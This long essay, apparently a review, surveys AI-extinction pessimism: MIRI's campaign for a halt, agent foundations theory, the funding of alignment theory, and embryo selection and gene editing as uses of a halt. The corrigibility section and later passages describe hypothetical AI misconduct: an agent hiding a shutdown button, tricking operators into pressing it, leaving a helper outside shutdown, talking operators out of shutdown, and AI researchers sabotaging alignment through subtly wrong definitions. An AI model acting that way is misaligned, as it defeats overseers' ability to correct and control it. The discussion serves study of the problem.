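People who are told that everyone is going to die may ignore the subject or give up. *Defeatism as Disempowerment* accepts that AI is dangerous but warns of a pitfall in fear-based approaches. The research on reminders of death that Trippenbach and colleagues cite suggests that denial is more likely than despair, since frightened people tend to avoid or reject the message. MIRI's plan depends on people demanding a law, and neither denial nor despair would lead them to do so.

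There is little direct evidence on AI. At the Harvard talk, the share of people who strongly agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent. An audience that had given up probably wouldn't answer that way, but Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether anyone planned to do anything. MIRI says the outcome is lethal by default but "the situation is not hopeless", and it suggests actions readers can take, such as asking their representatives to support a halt.

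*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes its warning conditional, which gives people a reason to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Campaigners can lose much of their audience if they leave out that condition and say only that a famous researcher puts p(doom) at 95 percent, because this makes extinction sound inevitable. A campaigner who thinks a halt is unlikely should admit it when asked, but can honestly add that the chance of a halt depends partly on how many people try to bring one about.

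### Whether the warnings fed the race

One charge against the pessimists is that they helped create the companies they now want to stop. The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and that Sam Altman has credited him with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Transformer's reviewer writes that the warnings proved "intoxicating" as well as alarming, and names Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, as an example. People who heard that superintelligence would be the most powerful invention in history often decided they should build it themselves.

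The facts are hard to dispute, but their importance depends on what would have happened otherwise. Better chips and the commercial success of neural networks would probably have drawn money into AI eventually. For pessimists, this is only a partial defence, because they think even a few years' delay would have been very valuable.

The charge that warnings about AI encourage people to build it is weaker against MIRI's present campaign. Yudkowsky's early warnings reached a small circle of technologists and investors who were free to build what he described, while MIRI now speaks mainly to officials who could ban it. After Anthropic's record stock market debut, investors already know that AI is powerful.

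Governments could still make the founders' mistake. Vice President J.D. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others about AI getting out of control, when an interviewer asked him in 2025 whether the government could pause if that began to happen. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Some of Soares's friends thought Vance was intent on a suicidal race. Soares took it as a good sign that Vance was at least discussing the real problem.

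Vance's answer shows the danger of getting only half the message across. An official who learns that superintelligence would be immensely powerful, but not that its makers would lose control of it, has a new reason to hurry. This is one of the better arguments for MIRI's bluntness, because "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" makes clear that winning the race would not save the winner. But officials see evidence of AI's power whenever a company releases a better model, while they have to take the claim about losing control on trust.

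## Agent foundations research outside the labs

Nobody has a theory that predicts when an AI's aims will survive a large gain in ability, which is partly why officials have to take warnings about losing control of AI on trust. A few pessimists think building such a theory is the best use of their time. *What's next for the field of agent foundations* uses the term "agent foundations" for a field that now includes more than the work MIRI used to do.

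To train a safe goal into a system, a developer would need to know what it means for a trained network to have a goal, how to find out which goal it has, and whether it will keep that goal after it learns more or rewrites itself. Nobody can answer these questions precisely enough to check the answers, so pessimists don't trust training to produce a safe goal. *AFFINE a retrospective*, a report on a seminar for newcomers to the field, argues that researchers have not yet even stated the core problems of alignment satisfactorily.

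In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) explains why he works on agent foundations without running experiments. He argues that people already know the laws underlying AI, meaning the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and have to work out what will follow from them, whereas chemists had to infer the laws of matter from observation. He can't experiment on powerful agents because they don't exist yet, and he expects them to be deadly by default. So he reads mathematics, thinks, and tries to prove theorems.

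### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) tried to write down the goals of an agent that lets its operators correct it. The agent should tolerate shutdown, not deceive or manipulate its operators, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and make sure any system it builds does the same. They studied a very simple case in which the agent acts, sees whether its operators have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. One utility function, U_N, scores normal work, and another, U_S, scores shutting down.

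If the agent just switches from U_N to U_S when somebody presses the button, it has a stake in whether they press it. Suppose it expects 10 units from normal work and 4 from shutting down. It then gains by hiding the button. If shutting down is worth 15 units instead, it gains by tricking someone into pressing it. Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, had suggested paying the agent compensation whenever the button is pressed. After a first action a, the payment is:

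Compensation = E(U_N, given a and no press) − E(U_S, given a and a press)

If normal work is worth 10 units of utility and shutdown is worth 4, the agent gets 6 units of compensation when it is shut down. It expects 10 units either way, so it has no reason to interfere with the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If it builds a helper robot, for example, connecting the helper to the button might use 0.1 units. Leaving out the connection makes a shutdown go worse and so lowers U_S, but the compensation rises by the same amount. The agent therefore leaves it out to save the 0.1 units, and the button shuts down the agent but not the helper.

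Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all their requirements. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since tried agents that have preferences between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time, but no preference about how long they run before shutdown. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), he and his colleagues trained simple agents to behave this way in small grid worlds by reducing an agent's reward when it kept choosing the same lifespan. This is a rare example of corrigibility theory leading to a training method, though the agents were far simpler than frontier models.

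### Logical uncertainty

Ordinary probability theory describes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it would know the quadrillionth digit of pi without calculating it. Real people and machines need a way to assign reasonable probabilities to facts they haven't worked out. This matters for alignment because an agent deciding whether to trust a smarter successor has to predict what the successor's program will do without being able to trace every step.

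*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for such odds. It uses an imagined market in mathematical claims, where a share in a claim pays a dollar if the claim turns out to be true. The reasoner's probability for a claim is the price at which it will buy or sell a share. Each day a theorem-prover settles a few more claims. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader who follows a reasonably fast program and can lose only a limited amount can make unlimited profits at its prices.

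For instance, suppose the reasoner kept pricing "this digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents for successive distant digits. As far as anyone can tell, about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader could sell every share at 30 cents, pay out a dollar on about a tenth of them, and gain about 20 cents a share indefinitely. The reasoner has to learn to charge about 10 cents, and it can learn this long before it can compute the digits.

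Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this standard, and that any reasoner who meets it ends up with consistent probabilities and comes to trust its own later beliefs roughly as one would want. But the program is far too slow to use, and the guarantees hold only in the long run. Its probabilities could be unreasonable for a million years first. This is a serious limitation for anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's view that alignment must work on the first critical try, because they need to know how a system will reason at a particular time.

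### Embedded agency

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) collects the problems that arise because an AI is part of the world it thinks about. Most theory treats an agent like a video game player, who is outside the game, can hold all of it in mind, and affects it only through the controller. A real AI is much smaller than its world and runs on hardware it might alter. It has to predict a world that contains itself, hand tasks to successors that may be smarter, and keep its own parts from working against the whole.

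One of their examples is an agent that knows its own source code and has to choose between $5 and $10. It tries to prove what each choice would lead to. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent could prove that it takes the $5, it could also prove that taking the $10 would get it nothing, which would give it a reason to take the $5. This reasoning seems circular, but Löb's theorem can turn it into a valid proof, and the agent then takes the $5. The example matters because an agent has to consider what would happen if it acted differently, and nobody has a satisfactory account of what that means when its program already determines its choice.

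Abram Demski still works on successors and self-modification. His *Understanding Trust project update* (2026) describes two papers on when an agent should trust what it will become. The first treated self-modification as a separate kind of action whose effects were known with certainty. The second, from 2025, allowed for some chance that any action would disrupt the agent's own computation, which is closer to a real program's situation. Demski calls the second paper an incremental improvement.

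### Newer theories of concepts and agents

A developer who wants an AI to protect people needs the AI to have a concept that matches "people". John Wentworth and David Lorell study when two minds must share a concept. If a bent coin is flipped in two long series, someone could estimate its bias from either series alone. Once they know the bias, one series gives them no more information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent.

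*Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but explain it with different hidden variables. It proves that if one agent's variable is a natural latent, that variable can be worked out approximately from whatever variables the other agent uses to explain how the observations are connected. It also proves that no weaker condition guarantees this without further assumptions. This gives some hope that people could find their own concepts inside an AI. But it doesn't show which human concepts qualify ("fairness" may be a worse candidate than "tree") or where in a neural network to look for them.

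Demski puts most of his hope in condensation, a related theory by Sam Eisenstat. He thinks it may soon let researchers define agency, alignment and corrigibility in a way that still works after an AI has replaced the concepts it thinks with.

Vanessa Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AIs and defines what it means for one to be aligned with the other. Standard results in learning theory assume that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses the learner considers, which is unrealistic for an agent much smaller than its world. Kosoy's "infra-Bayesian" hypotheses can be incomplete. For example, a hypothesis might specify only that the chance of rain is between 20 and 40 percent, and the agent would then choose the action with the best worst-case result across that range.

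In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy proved limits on how much a learner of this kind loses while it is still learning. Their limits improve on earlier ones in two special cases, but they left open whether any algorithm could achieve this in a practical amount of time. The work is meant to lead to a protocol called Physicalist Superimitation, which would reliably learn a user's values and act on them. Kosoy sketches this protocol in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) and describes it as hypothesised.

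In the theory behind that protocol, agents could never prefer that a computation not happen, so they could not regard any experience as worse than nothing. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, listed in the index of LessWrong's *Agent foundations* posts for April 2025, tries to remove this restriction. Most progress in the field similarly involves repairing a definition that turned out to imply something absurd.

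### People, money and institutions

Very few people do this work. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates how many full-time researchers work on each line of technical safety research. The table gives a selection of these estimates from the Shallow Review website.

| Line of research | Full-time researchers | Papers listed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 6 |
| Natural abstractions, including natural latents | 1–10 | 10 |
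| Tiling agents (trust in successors) | 1–10 | 4 |
| Corrigibility not covered elsewhere | 1–10 | 9 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 5–10 | 4 |
| Sparse coding (finding readable features in models) | 50–100 | 44 |
| Reverse-engineering models | 100–200 | 33 |

The reviewers warn they are not specialists in most of these subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. Some theorists also appear under several headings. Still, the highest estimates for the five lines of theory add up to 43 people, less than half the lowest estimate for reverse-engineering alone.

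After the agent foundations team left MIRI in 2024, its members had no shared institution. The Agent Foundations Field Network, or AFFINE, tried to raise money for several of them but got relatively little, and individuals kept applying for grants separately. Grants and donations paid for Demski's research in 2025 and 2026, and he has asked for funding for 2027 on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects. Kosoy's agenda has more established funders, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving.

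AFFINE has since turned to training newcomers. It held its first seminar from 28 April to 28 May 2026 in Hostačov, near Prague, with thirty participants and mentors such as Demski. The organisers think that funders and short training programmes push talented people towards work they can finish in a few months, so they told participants that nobody would judge their output. The participants didn't believe this and kept trying to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually told them plainly to do ambitious theory and avoid anything they could get far with in a month, which helped.

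On average, participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. The organisers admit they can't measure whether the seminar achieved their main aim of getting participants to think freely about the whole problem. In a later funding request, AFFINE planned a second seminar for January and asked for enough to pay its core team of three the minimum wage for two months.

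*Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, another organisation that supports basic research. The donor thought some of this research was unlikely to pay off but might be critical if AI improved more suddenly than expected, or if there turned out to be more time.

Resolution works on a very different scale. Researchers from the AI Security Institute and a smaller group called Timaeus announced the nonprofit in 2026 under the name Sequent. It hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its chief, Geoffrey Irving, helped develop RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind. Agent foundations is one of many subjects it plans to study, but most of its early work will probably concern neural networks and how people can supervise AIs more capable than themselves.

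Resolution's founders considered joining a lab, which would have given them access to the best models. They stayed outside partly because they may find only reasons why alignment is hard, and in that case "it is easier to be loud from the outside". They also think safety research at the labs has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. Pessimists who want to do theory can now hope for a proper salary outside the labs, at least if they have research experience. Resolution doesn't plan to train beginners, and it concedes that it may take experienced people away from smaller groups.

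### From a theorem to a frontier lab

For theory to prevent a catastrophe, researchers have to find the right concepts, prove something useful with them, and turn the result into a method that works on real neural networks. Whoever builds the dangerous system then has to adopt it. Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* suggests that a theory for detecting whether a trained system contains an optimiser might improve safety tests. It also suggests that a theory of optimisers that are powerful only within a limited domain might help engineers build systems whose effects stay within that domain.

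Resolution hopes to narrow the gap between theory and practice with what it calls asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough data and training time. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution would therefore prove them under simplifying assumptions and try to make actual training match those assumptions as closely as possible. Like logical induction, these guarantees do not specify how much data and time are enough.

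Resolution's founders write that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how frontier models work. Logical induction is ten years old and has no known use in a frontier model. Nine years passed between Soares and colleagues' paper on corrigibility and Thornley's experiments in grid worlds. RLHF took less time. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that it worked on games and simulated robots, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT five years later. But RLHF was a working method from the start, and it made products better. A lab would adopt a safeguard that made its model slower or less useful only if a law required it or its chief executive was very worried about the risk.

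On the fairly optimistic assumption that the theory takes five more years, the method three and adoption two, work that began in late 2026 would reach a frontier model in late 2036. The median MIRI researcher in the 2023 poll expected AGI in about 2032. Some theorists hope to be much faster. *Idealized agents are approximate causal mirrors* was fairly optimistic about a robust solution to alignment by 2030, though it called that deadline "semi-arbitrary". Unless progress is that fast, the work will probably be ready in time only if there is a halt to AI development or someone finds a way to make one of the steps much shorter.

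Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) gives another reason to continue. If AI systems take over alignment research, they will need directions, and giving them an unfinished human theory is better than leaving the choice entirely to them. The argument is sensible, but its value depends on whether anyone can trust the AI systems that finish the work.

### Whether progress could be sudden

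The commenter on MIRI's strategy update who had counted only 10 to 20 original attempts thought that its leaders had lost hope too soon. The commenter wrote that conceptual progress is often invisible from outside until somebody publishes work that makes everything clear. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity, but they were too attached to the usual notions of space and time to take the last step, which Einstein took in 1905.

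A simple calculation supports the claim that failure so far means little. Suppose 15 people have each spent ten years on original approaches, for a total of 150 researcher-years, and every year of work has the same small chance of success. The chance that they would have found nothing by now is 47 percent if the problem takes 200 researcher-years on average, and 99 percent if it takes 20,000. Someone who initially thought these two cases equally likely should still give the easier one a probability of about 32 percent. If the 15 shared many assumptions, as the commenter believed, their failure is even weaker evidence.

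MIRI's leaders can answer that they saw how the attempts failed as well as how many did. A problem looks harder than one nobody has examined if every attempted fix breaks something else, as with the shutdown button. This is a fair reason to be more pessimistic than the number of failures alone suggests, but it is still a judgement by people who worked on the problem with similar ideas.

Einstein and Darwin could also check their ideas against a great many observations, which agent foundations lacks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the same episode from physics to make almost the opposite point, since it took Michelson and Morley's experiments as well as Einstein's theory to persuade physicists that light did not need an ether to carry it. Darwin spent about twenty years collecting evidence between his first notes on evolution and his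 book.

This is the main complaint in a long reply to Altair. The critic, who does not work in AI safety, argued that experiments are how people find out whether elegant mathematics describes the world, and that people remember the few beautiful theories that proved useful and forget the rest. Altair had compared his field to the theory of computation, which Turing developed before anyone had built a modern computer. The critic suspected that computation is unusual in having such a neat definition. The critic also said theorists could test their ideas on people and on today's AI models, and asked why a theory of agency that explains nothing about either would apply to the first dangerous AI.

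Another reader defended Altair by listing ideas that began as pure thought, including information theory and Schrödinger's prediction that the gene would be an irregular crystal. The critic replied that scientists then tested those ideas and threw out the ones that failed. Both seem to be right about different stages of the work, since someone had to imagine the irregular crystal before anyone could recognise it in DNA.

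Altair's best example supports the same conclusion. He points out that nuclear physicists got chain reactions and explosions mostly right on the first try, as alignment researchers need to do. But Enrico Fermi's team built many smaller piles of uranium and graphite and measured the neutrons in each before it built the one that sustained a reaction. Theorists who want to match that record should probably work more closely with experimenters than Altair does.

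### Help from AI mathematicians

AI systems might shorten the theory step. Resolution's founders point out that frontier models now do research mathematics, and that one recently disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. They also note that AI programmers have become good enough since late 2025 to run experiments with little help.

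Theorists report mixed results from using language models in their research. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a forum discussion from 2026, a colleague of Lorell's wrote that Lorell tries to hand something to a language model at least once a day. The colleague said the models are good at finding known facts, can sometimes combine a few of them into a dense proof, and have dramatically sped up the pair's coding. But for anything new they were "almost always useless", stringing together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. A later reply said it was too early to judge the latest models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Demski was more impressed. The AFFINE retrospective quotes him as saying that Claude 4.8 had passed "some sort of tipping point" and that he could now keep making progress with it.

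These are a few people's impressions, and they don't necessarily conflict. A model may be very useful once somebody has stated a problem well and nearly useless before that. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is correct, as with a proof, and fuzzy if they can't. Fuzzy tasks are most dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong. Developers train models to produce answers that people approve of, so the errors that remain on these tasks will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

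Agent foundations involves both kinds of task. Suppose an AI proves that a certain design never resists shutdown. A computer can check the proof. But if the definition of "resist" covers only physical interference, the proof could be correct and an agent with that design could still talk its operators out of shutting it down and kill everyone. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and say that AI systems do not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers.

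Another danger is treating studies as independent evidence when they may share the same errors. Suppose ten studies each have a 90 percent chance of being right about whether a system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if they all rest on one assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, that chance is at least 5 percent. Copies of the same model share their training and probably many of their blind spots, so thousands of AI-written studies could make people far more confident without making the system much safer. In most sciences later experiments would expose the mistake, but in alignment the first sign of it could be a misaligned AI that somebody has already released.

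Bowkis and colleagues make this argument even for AI systems that are honestly trying to help. A researcher with a very high risk estimate would also consider sabotage, expecting that an AI capable of solving alignment might have its own aims and that a subtly wrong definition would be an ideal place to hide them.

Irving and Jacob Pfau helped write that paper and then helped found Resolution, which plans to spend heavily on automated research. They acknowledge the tension and say they are not confident that automation will work in time. They plan to require every result to pass two tests, mathematical proof and experiment. That should catch many mistakes, but a bad definition could still pass both, because researchers who accepted it would probably design their experiments around it too.

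Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, gives the best reason for optimism. Companies face the same difficulty when they automate other valuable work whose quality is hard to judge, so they will put a lot of effort into overcoming it. But he cautions that mistakes in other fields may matter less, solutions may arrive too late, and some alignment research may be harder to evaluate than almost anything else.

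The organisers of AFFINE's seminar conclude that people who can find the right questions will become the scarce resource. This conclusion suits an organisation that trains such people, but it follows fairly directly from what the models are good and bad at. A pessimist who agrees could let AI systems search the literature and prove theorems while humans argue about definitions. This would save less time than one might expect from the machines' speed. If a theory needs five years of work, two of them for proofs, it would still take three years even if AI made the proofs instant.

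## Human intelligence enhancement as the use of a long halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to use a halt to make some people much smarter, and to leave alignment to those people. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers could finish a theory of alignment even with decades.

They explain why on their book's website, in *Why would making humans smarter help?* Alignment doesn't seem unsolvable to them, but they expect researchers who think they have solved it to usually be wrong. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they were close to making gold. In most sciences failed experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but that doesn't help when there is only one critical try. They take some hope from Einstein, who worked out general relativity mostly by thinking hard about a few hints in the data. People a step or two smarter than him might notice when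 they were rationalising and stop expecting bad ideas to work.

History is less encouraging than this suggests. Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy, and Einstein spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Despite their great intelligence, neither man realized he was on the wrong track. Perhaps a still smarter person would, but Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that this might happen, and they say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work. They are more confident that enhancement deserves much more money than it gets, and they also want people to explore other uses of a halt.

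Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper on logical induction, surveys the possible methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, published under the name tsvibt. He wants to create many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average. IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so this would be an IQ of about 205, if the scale is still meaningful that high. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, so probably nobody alive has.

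### Choosing embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already pay companies to rank their embryos by a polygenic score. This adds up the small estimated effects of a great many DNA variants on a trait such as IQ. The expected gain from picking the embryo with the highest score is:

Gain = i × r × s

Here i is how many standard deviations the best embryo is typically above the average of the group (1.54 for ten embryos), s is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings (about 10.6 points), and r is the correlation between siblings' scores and their IQs. The share of the IQ differences between siblings that the score explains is r².

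GeneSmith, a software developer who runs a gene-editing startup, gives his own estimates in *How to Make Superbabies* (2025). They closely match the formula's results for a score that explains 15 percent of sibling differences.

| Embryos | Gain if the score explains 5% | Gain if it explains 15% | GeneSmith's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 2.3 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 6 |
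| 100 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| 200 | 6.5 | 11.3 | 11.5 |

The important question is whether 15 percent is realistic. Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, says that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15 percent of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 percent among siblings. The score partly reflects the family a child grows up in, which is the same for embryos of the same parents. A score for IQ rather than education may lose less among siblings. A 2021 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found no statistically significant difference in expected education between embryos selected for it and embryos picked at random from the same parents.

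Better data would help only up to a point. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern calculated from 2016 and 2017 data that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 9 IQ points, even with a score that captured everything common DNA variants can predict. That is less than a tenth of what Benson-Tilsen wants.

### Editing embryos

Selection can only pick from the combinations of genes that chance produces, whereas editing can put many favourable variants into one embryo. GeneSmith estimates that 500 edits would raise IQ by about 50 points, compared with 12 points for choosing among 500 embryos. Benson-Tilsen gets a similar figure from a different calculation. Existing polygenic scores explain more than 12 percent of the variation in IQ, so each standard deviation added to the score should add about a third of a standard deviation to IQ. If scientists could raise the score by ten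 standard deviations, IQ would rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

That is still less than half of his goal. For the same shift of ten standard deviations in the score to raise IQ by seven standard deviations, the score would have to explain about 49 percent of the variation in IQ. Gwern estimates that common variants explain at least 33 percent, or at least 44 percent with better IQ tests. So average parents could have a child at the target level only if geneticists built a nearly perfect score or pushed the genome even further from anything that occurs naturally.

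These calculations depend on the effects continuing to add up far outside the normal range. GeneSmith points out that breeders have raised the weight of chickens by about 40 standard deviations, mostly by combining variants that already existed. But breeders could check each generation before going further, and modern meat chickens aren't very healthy. GeneSmith himself advises against taking the first enhanced children much beyond natural human variation, which seems to rule out Benson-Tilsen's target for at least a generation.

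Editing also needs better knowledge than selection does, because a variant can predict intelligence just by sitting near another variant that affects it, and editing the wrong one would do nothing. GeneSmith says his estimates allow for this. Hank Greely, a law professor and bioethicist at Stanford, is much more sceptical. He said in Fortune's *Silicon Valley sets its sights on building the perfect baby* (2025) that scientists "know almost nothing about" areas such as intelligence. Geneticists can predict a little of the variation between people without understanding how the genes work, so Greely and Benson-Tilsen may agree about the data. Greely's point weakens a plan for hundreds of edits more than it weakens a modest ranking of embryos.

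The laboratory methods don't exist yet either. GeneSmith thinks scientists can make up to about five edits in the day after fertilisation, and in early 2025 he put the record in stem cells at about ten. He plans to edit stem cells repeatedly, check each change, and then turn a cell into an embryo. The best evidence that this last step is possible comes from Sergiy Velychko, who altered a protein used to make stem cells and greatly improved the survival of mice grown from them. The cells still lost some of the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is getting these marks right. Velychko wanted $4 million to try the method in monkeys, but GeneSmith had raised only about $100,000 for his research.

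### Editing adults and emulating brains

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), by GeneSmith and a co-author known as kman, proposes delivering gene editors to the adult brain to change the same kinds of variants. No one has shown that this makes any adult more intelligent.

Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for gene editing in adults is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Many of the relevant genes act in childhood, and the editors would miss many cells and can damage DNA. But a gain of 30 points would be extremely valuable in someone who was already a leading mathematician. Editing adults would also let an institution choose people whose character and judgement others had known for years, which is impossible with embryos.

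Brain emulation means scanning a human brain and running a working simulation of it on a computer. An emulated researcher could think faster than a person, copy itself, and test changes to its own mind, so the size of the gain is impossible to estimate. It is also impossible to estimate when emulation might arrive. Benson-Tilsen notes that scientists understand some of the fast processes in a neuron but very little about those that take more than a few seconds, and a thinking brain needs both.

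Benson-Tilsen considers emulation the most dangerous method. A partly successful emulation could be a major step towards AGI, and engineers who filled gaps by trial and error might create a humanlike mind with distorted values. Soares and Yudkowsky have been more favourable to emulation, and in its 2024 strategy MIRI gave uploading, another word for emulation, as an example of the enhancement it wanted. A pessimist who distrusts AI because nobody can check its aims should probably share Benson-Tilsen's worry. He also considers wiring brains together, but implants now make fewer than 10,000 connections, and he guesses that a large gain would take more than a million.

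### How long the halt would have to last

An embryo selected in 2027 will be 25 in 2052, about the age at which a researcher starts serious work. Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced researchers to need "a significant number of years or decades" after that. In the table, this work takes twenty years and the halt starts in 2027. The dates for the two editing methods are invented, since nobody knows when either will work. The last two columns give the chance that the halt lasts until the work is finished.

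| Method | First researchers start | Work finished | Length of halt | 2% yearly risk of collapse | 5% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection in 2027 | 2052 | 2072 | 45 years | 40% | 10% |
| Embryo editing, ready in 2037 | 2062 | 2082 | 55 years | 33% | 6% |
| Adult editing, ready in 2040 | 2040 | 2060 | 33 years | 51% | 18% |

Only the method in the first row exists today, and its gains are far too small. A realistic plan based on embryos therefore needs a halt of about half a century. No ban on such a valuable technology has stayed effective for that long while the means of breaking it got cheaper.

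GeneSmith reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He thinks it more likely than not that AI will take over before the first generation of enhanced children grows up. He expects gene editing to matter strategically in perhaps 10 to 20 percent of futures, those in which AGI takes a long time or a disaster or war delays it. He calls enhancement a backup plan and argues that tens to hundreds of millions of dollars would be a small price for one. His company would benefit from that spending, but he doesn't seem to be overselling gene editing, given how unlikely he thinks it is to matter.

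Researchers have some reason to start before any halt exists. In the embryo-editing row, having the method ten years sooner would raise the halt's chance of lasting long enough from 33 to 40 percent, assuming the lower risk of collapse. Ordinary embryo selection probably doesn't need help from pessimists, since parents already pay for it to protect their children's health. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports one company's claim that most people gain one to four years of healthy life. A donor interested in alignment would probably achieve more by funding neglected work such as Velychko's monkey experiments.

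### Whether smarter people would reduce the risk

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen defends the basic assumption that raising human intelligence would probably reduce the risk from AI. He argues that lowering it would not reduce the risk, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest. He also thinks that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones, because building a safe AI takes much more understanding than building a lethal one.

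A pessimist could reasonably answer yes to his question. A less intelligent humanity might never have invented modern AI, or might have taken another century. Benson-Tilsen takes this argument seriously and collects reasons to think enhancement would backfire in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026). Extra intelligence would most help difficult theoretical research, including research on new kinds of AI. It would help less with explaining the danger to legislators, which mostly takes time and patience. Clever children might also go where the money and prestige are, as clever people do now.

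A halt would remove much of the money and prestige, but not the whole problem. Enhanced people would be best at theoretical AI research, which is the hardest kind to police, and the first of them would reach adulthood decades into the halt. Benson-Tilsen assumes that everyone would eventually have access to enhancement, because he thinks restricting it to people of good character would be mostly impractical and ethically fraught. So a government couldn't count on the whole enhanced generation to work on safety.

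Enhanced people would not necessarily be wise, either. Benson-Tilsen replies that wisdom and good judgement are difficult mental tasks, so greater ability should help with them. That is plausible for judgement, but the argument doesn't extend to kindness, which he deliberately leaves out of his definition of intelligence. One reader of GeneSmith's post argued that the usual fear about AI, that a more intelligent species may treat us as we treat animals, applies even better to enhanced humans.

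Yudkowsky and Soares answer that modestly enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else. They expect the remaining problems to be manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, the enhancement is gradual, and they work in a well-designed institution. They admit that it is reasonable to fear a power grab. This answer is fairly convincing for adults who gain 30 IQ points, but weaker for children far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, because nobody has experience with such people. Parents also can't promise that a child will be altruistic or will want to study alignment. If one in ten wanted to study it, a team of 100 would require 1,000 enhanced children.

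### Safety, fairness and law

Mistakes in embryo editing would harm children who never consented, and their descendants could inherit the changes. Greely, speaking in NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025), warned against bringing Silicon Valley's habits to reproduction, where "the things you are breaking are babies". Many bioethicists told NPR that the renewed interest in embryo editing was a modern form of eugenics. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a baby can't consent and that embryo engineering is the most politically contentious method, but he thinks scientists can reduce the dangers enough to make it worthwhile.

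The benefits would also be unequal, and not only because of price. Merchant says the education score explains almost none of the variation among people of colour. Geneticists have built such scores mainly from the DNA of people with European ancestry, so the families who would gain least belong to groups that earlier eugenicists persecuted. More diverse data could reduce this gap. Merchant worries less about a genetic divide than about how embryo screening could reshape social institutions. An opinion article from Live Science (2026) adds that no agreed standard exists for how accurate the science must be before clinics use it on embryos.

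Congress blocks the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for heritable gene editing through a clause in the annual budget. According to GeneSmith, more than a dozen countries have no law against it and five others allow exceptions, mostly for health. A company could therefore start abroad by using it to prevent a serious inherited disease. Doing so wouldn't show that making hundreds of edits for intelligence was safe. A careful regulator might want to watch the first edited children grow up before allowing many more, which would add about 20 years to the halt.

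### A purpose for the halt, at the cost of a longer one

Enhancement fixes a gap in the pessimists' plan. If present researchers can't recognise a solution to alignment, a halt without more capable researchers only postpones the disaster. Soares has suggested that researchers pursue enhancement or emulation instead of building AGI from scratch, partly because regulators would find success easier to recognise. It is far easier for a government to test whether a 25-year-old can solve problems that defeat everyone else than to test whether a superintelligence is safe.

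Officials of ordinary ability would eventually have to decide whether to believe enhanced researchers who said they had solved alignment. If nobody else could check what those researchers understood, officials would have to rely on the researchers' honesty and on whether they agreed with one another. Enhanced humans would probably be easier to trust than an AI with an alien mind, but rival governments would each want enhanced experts of their own.

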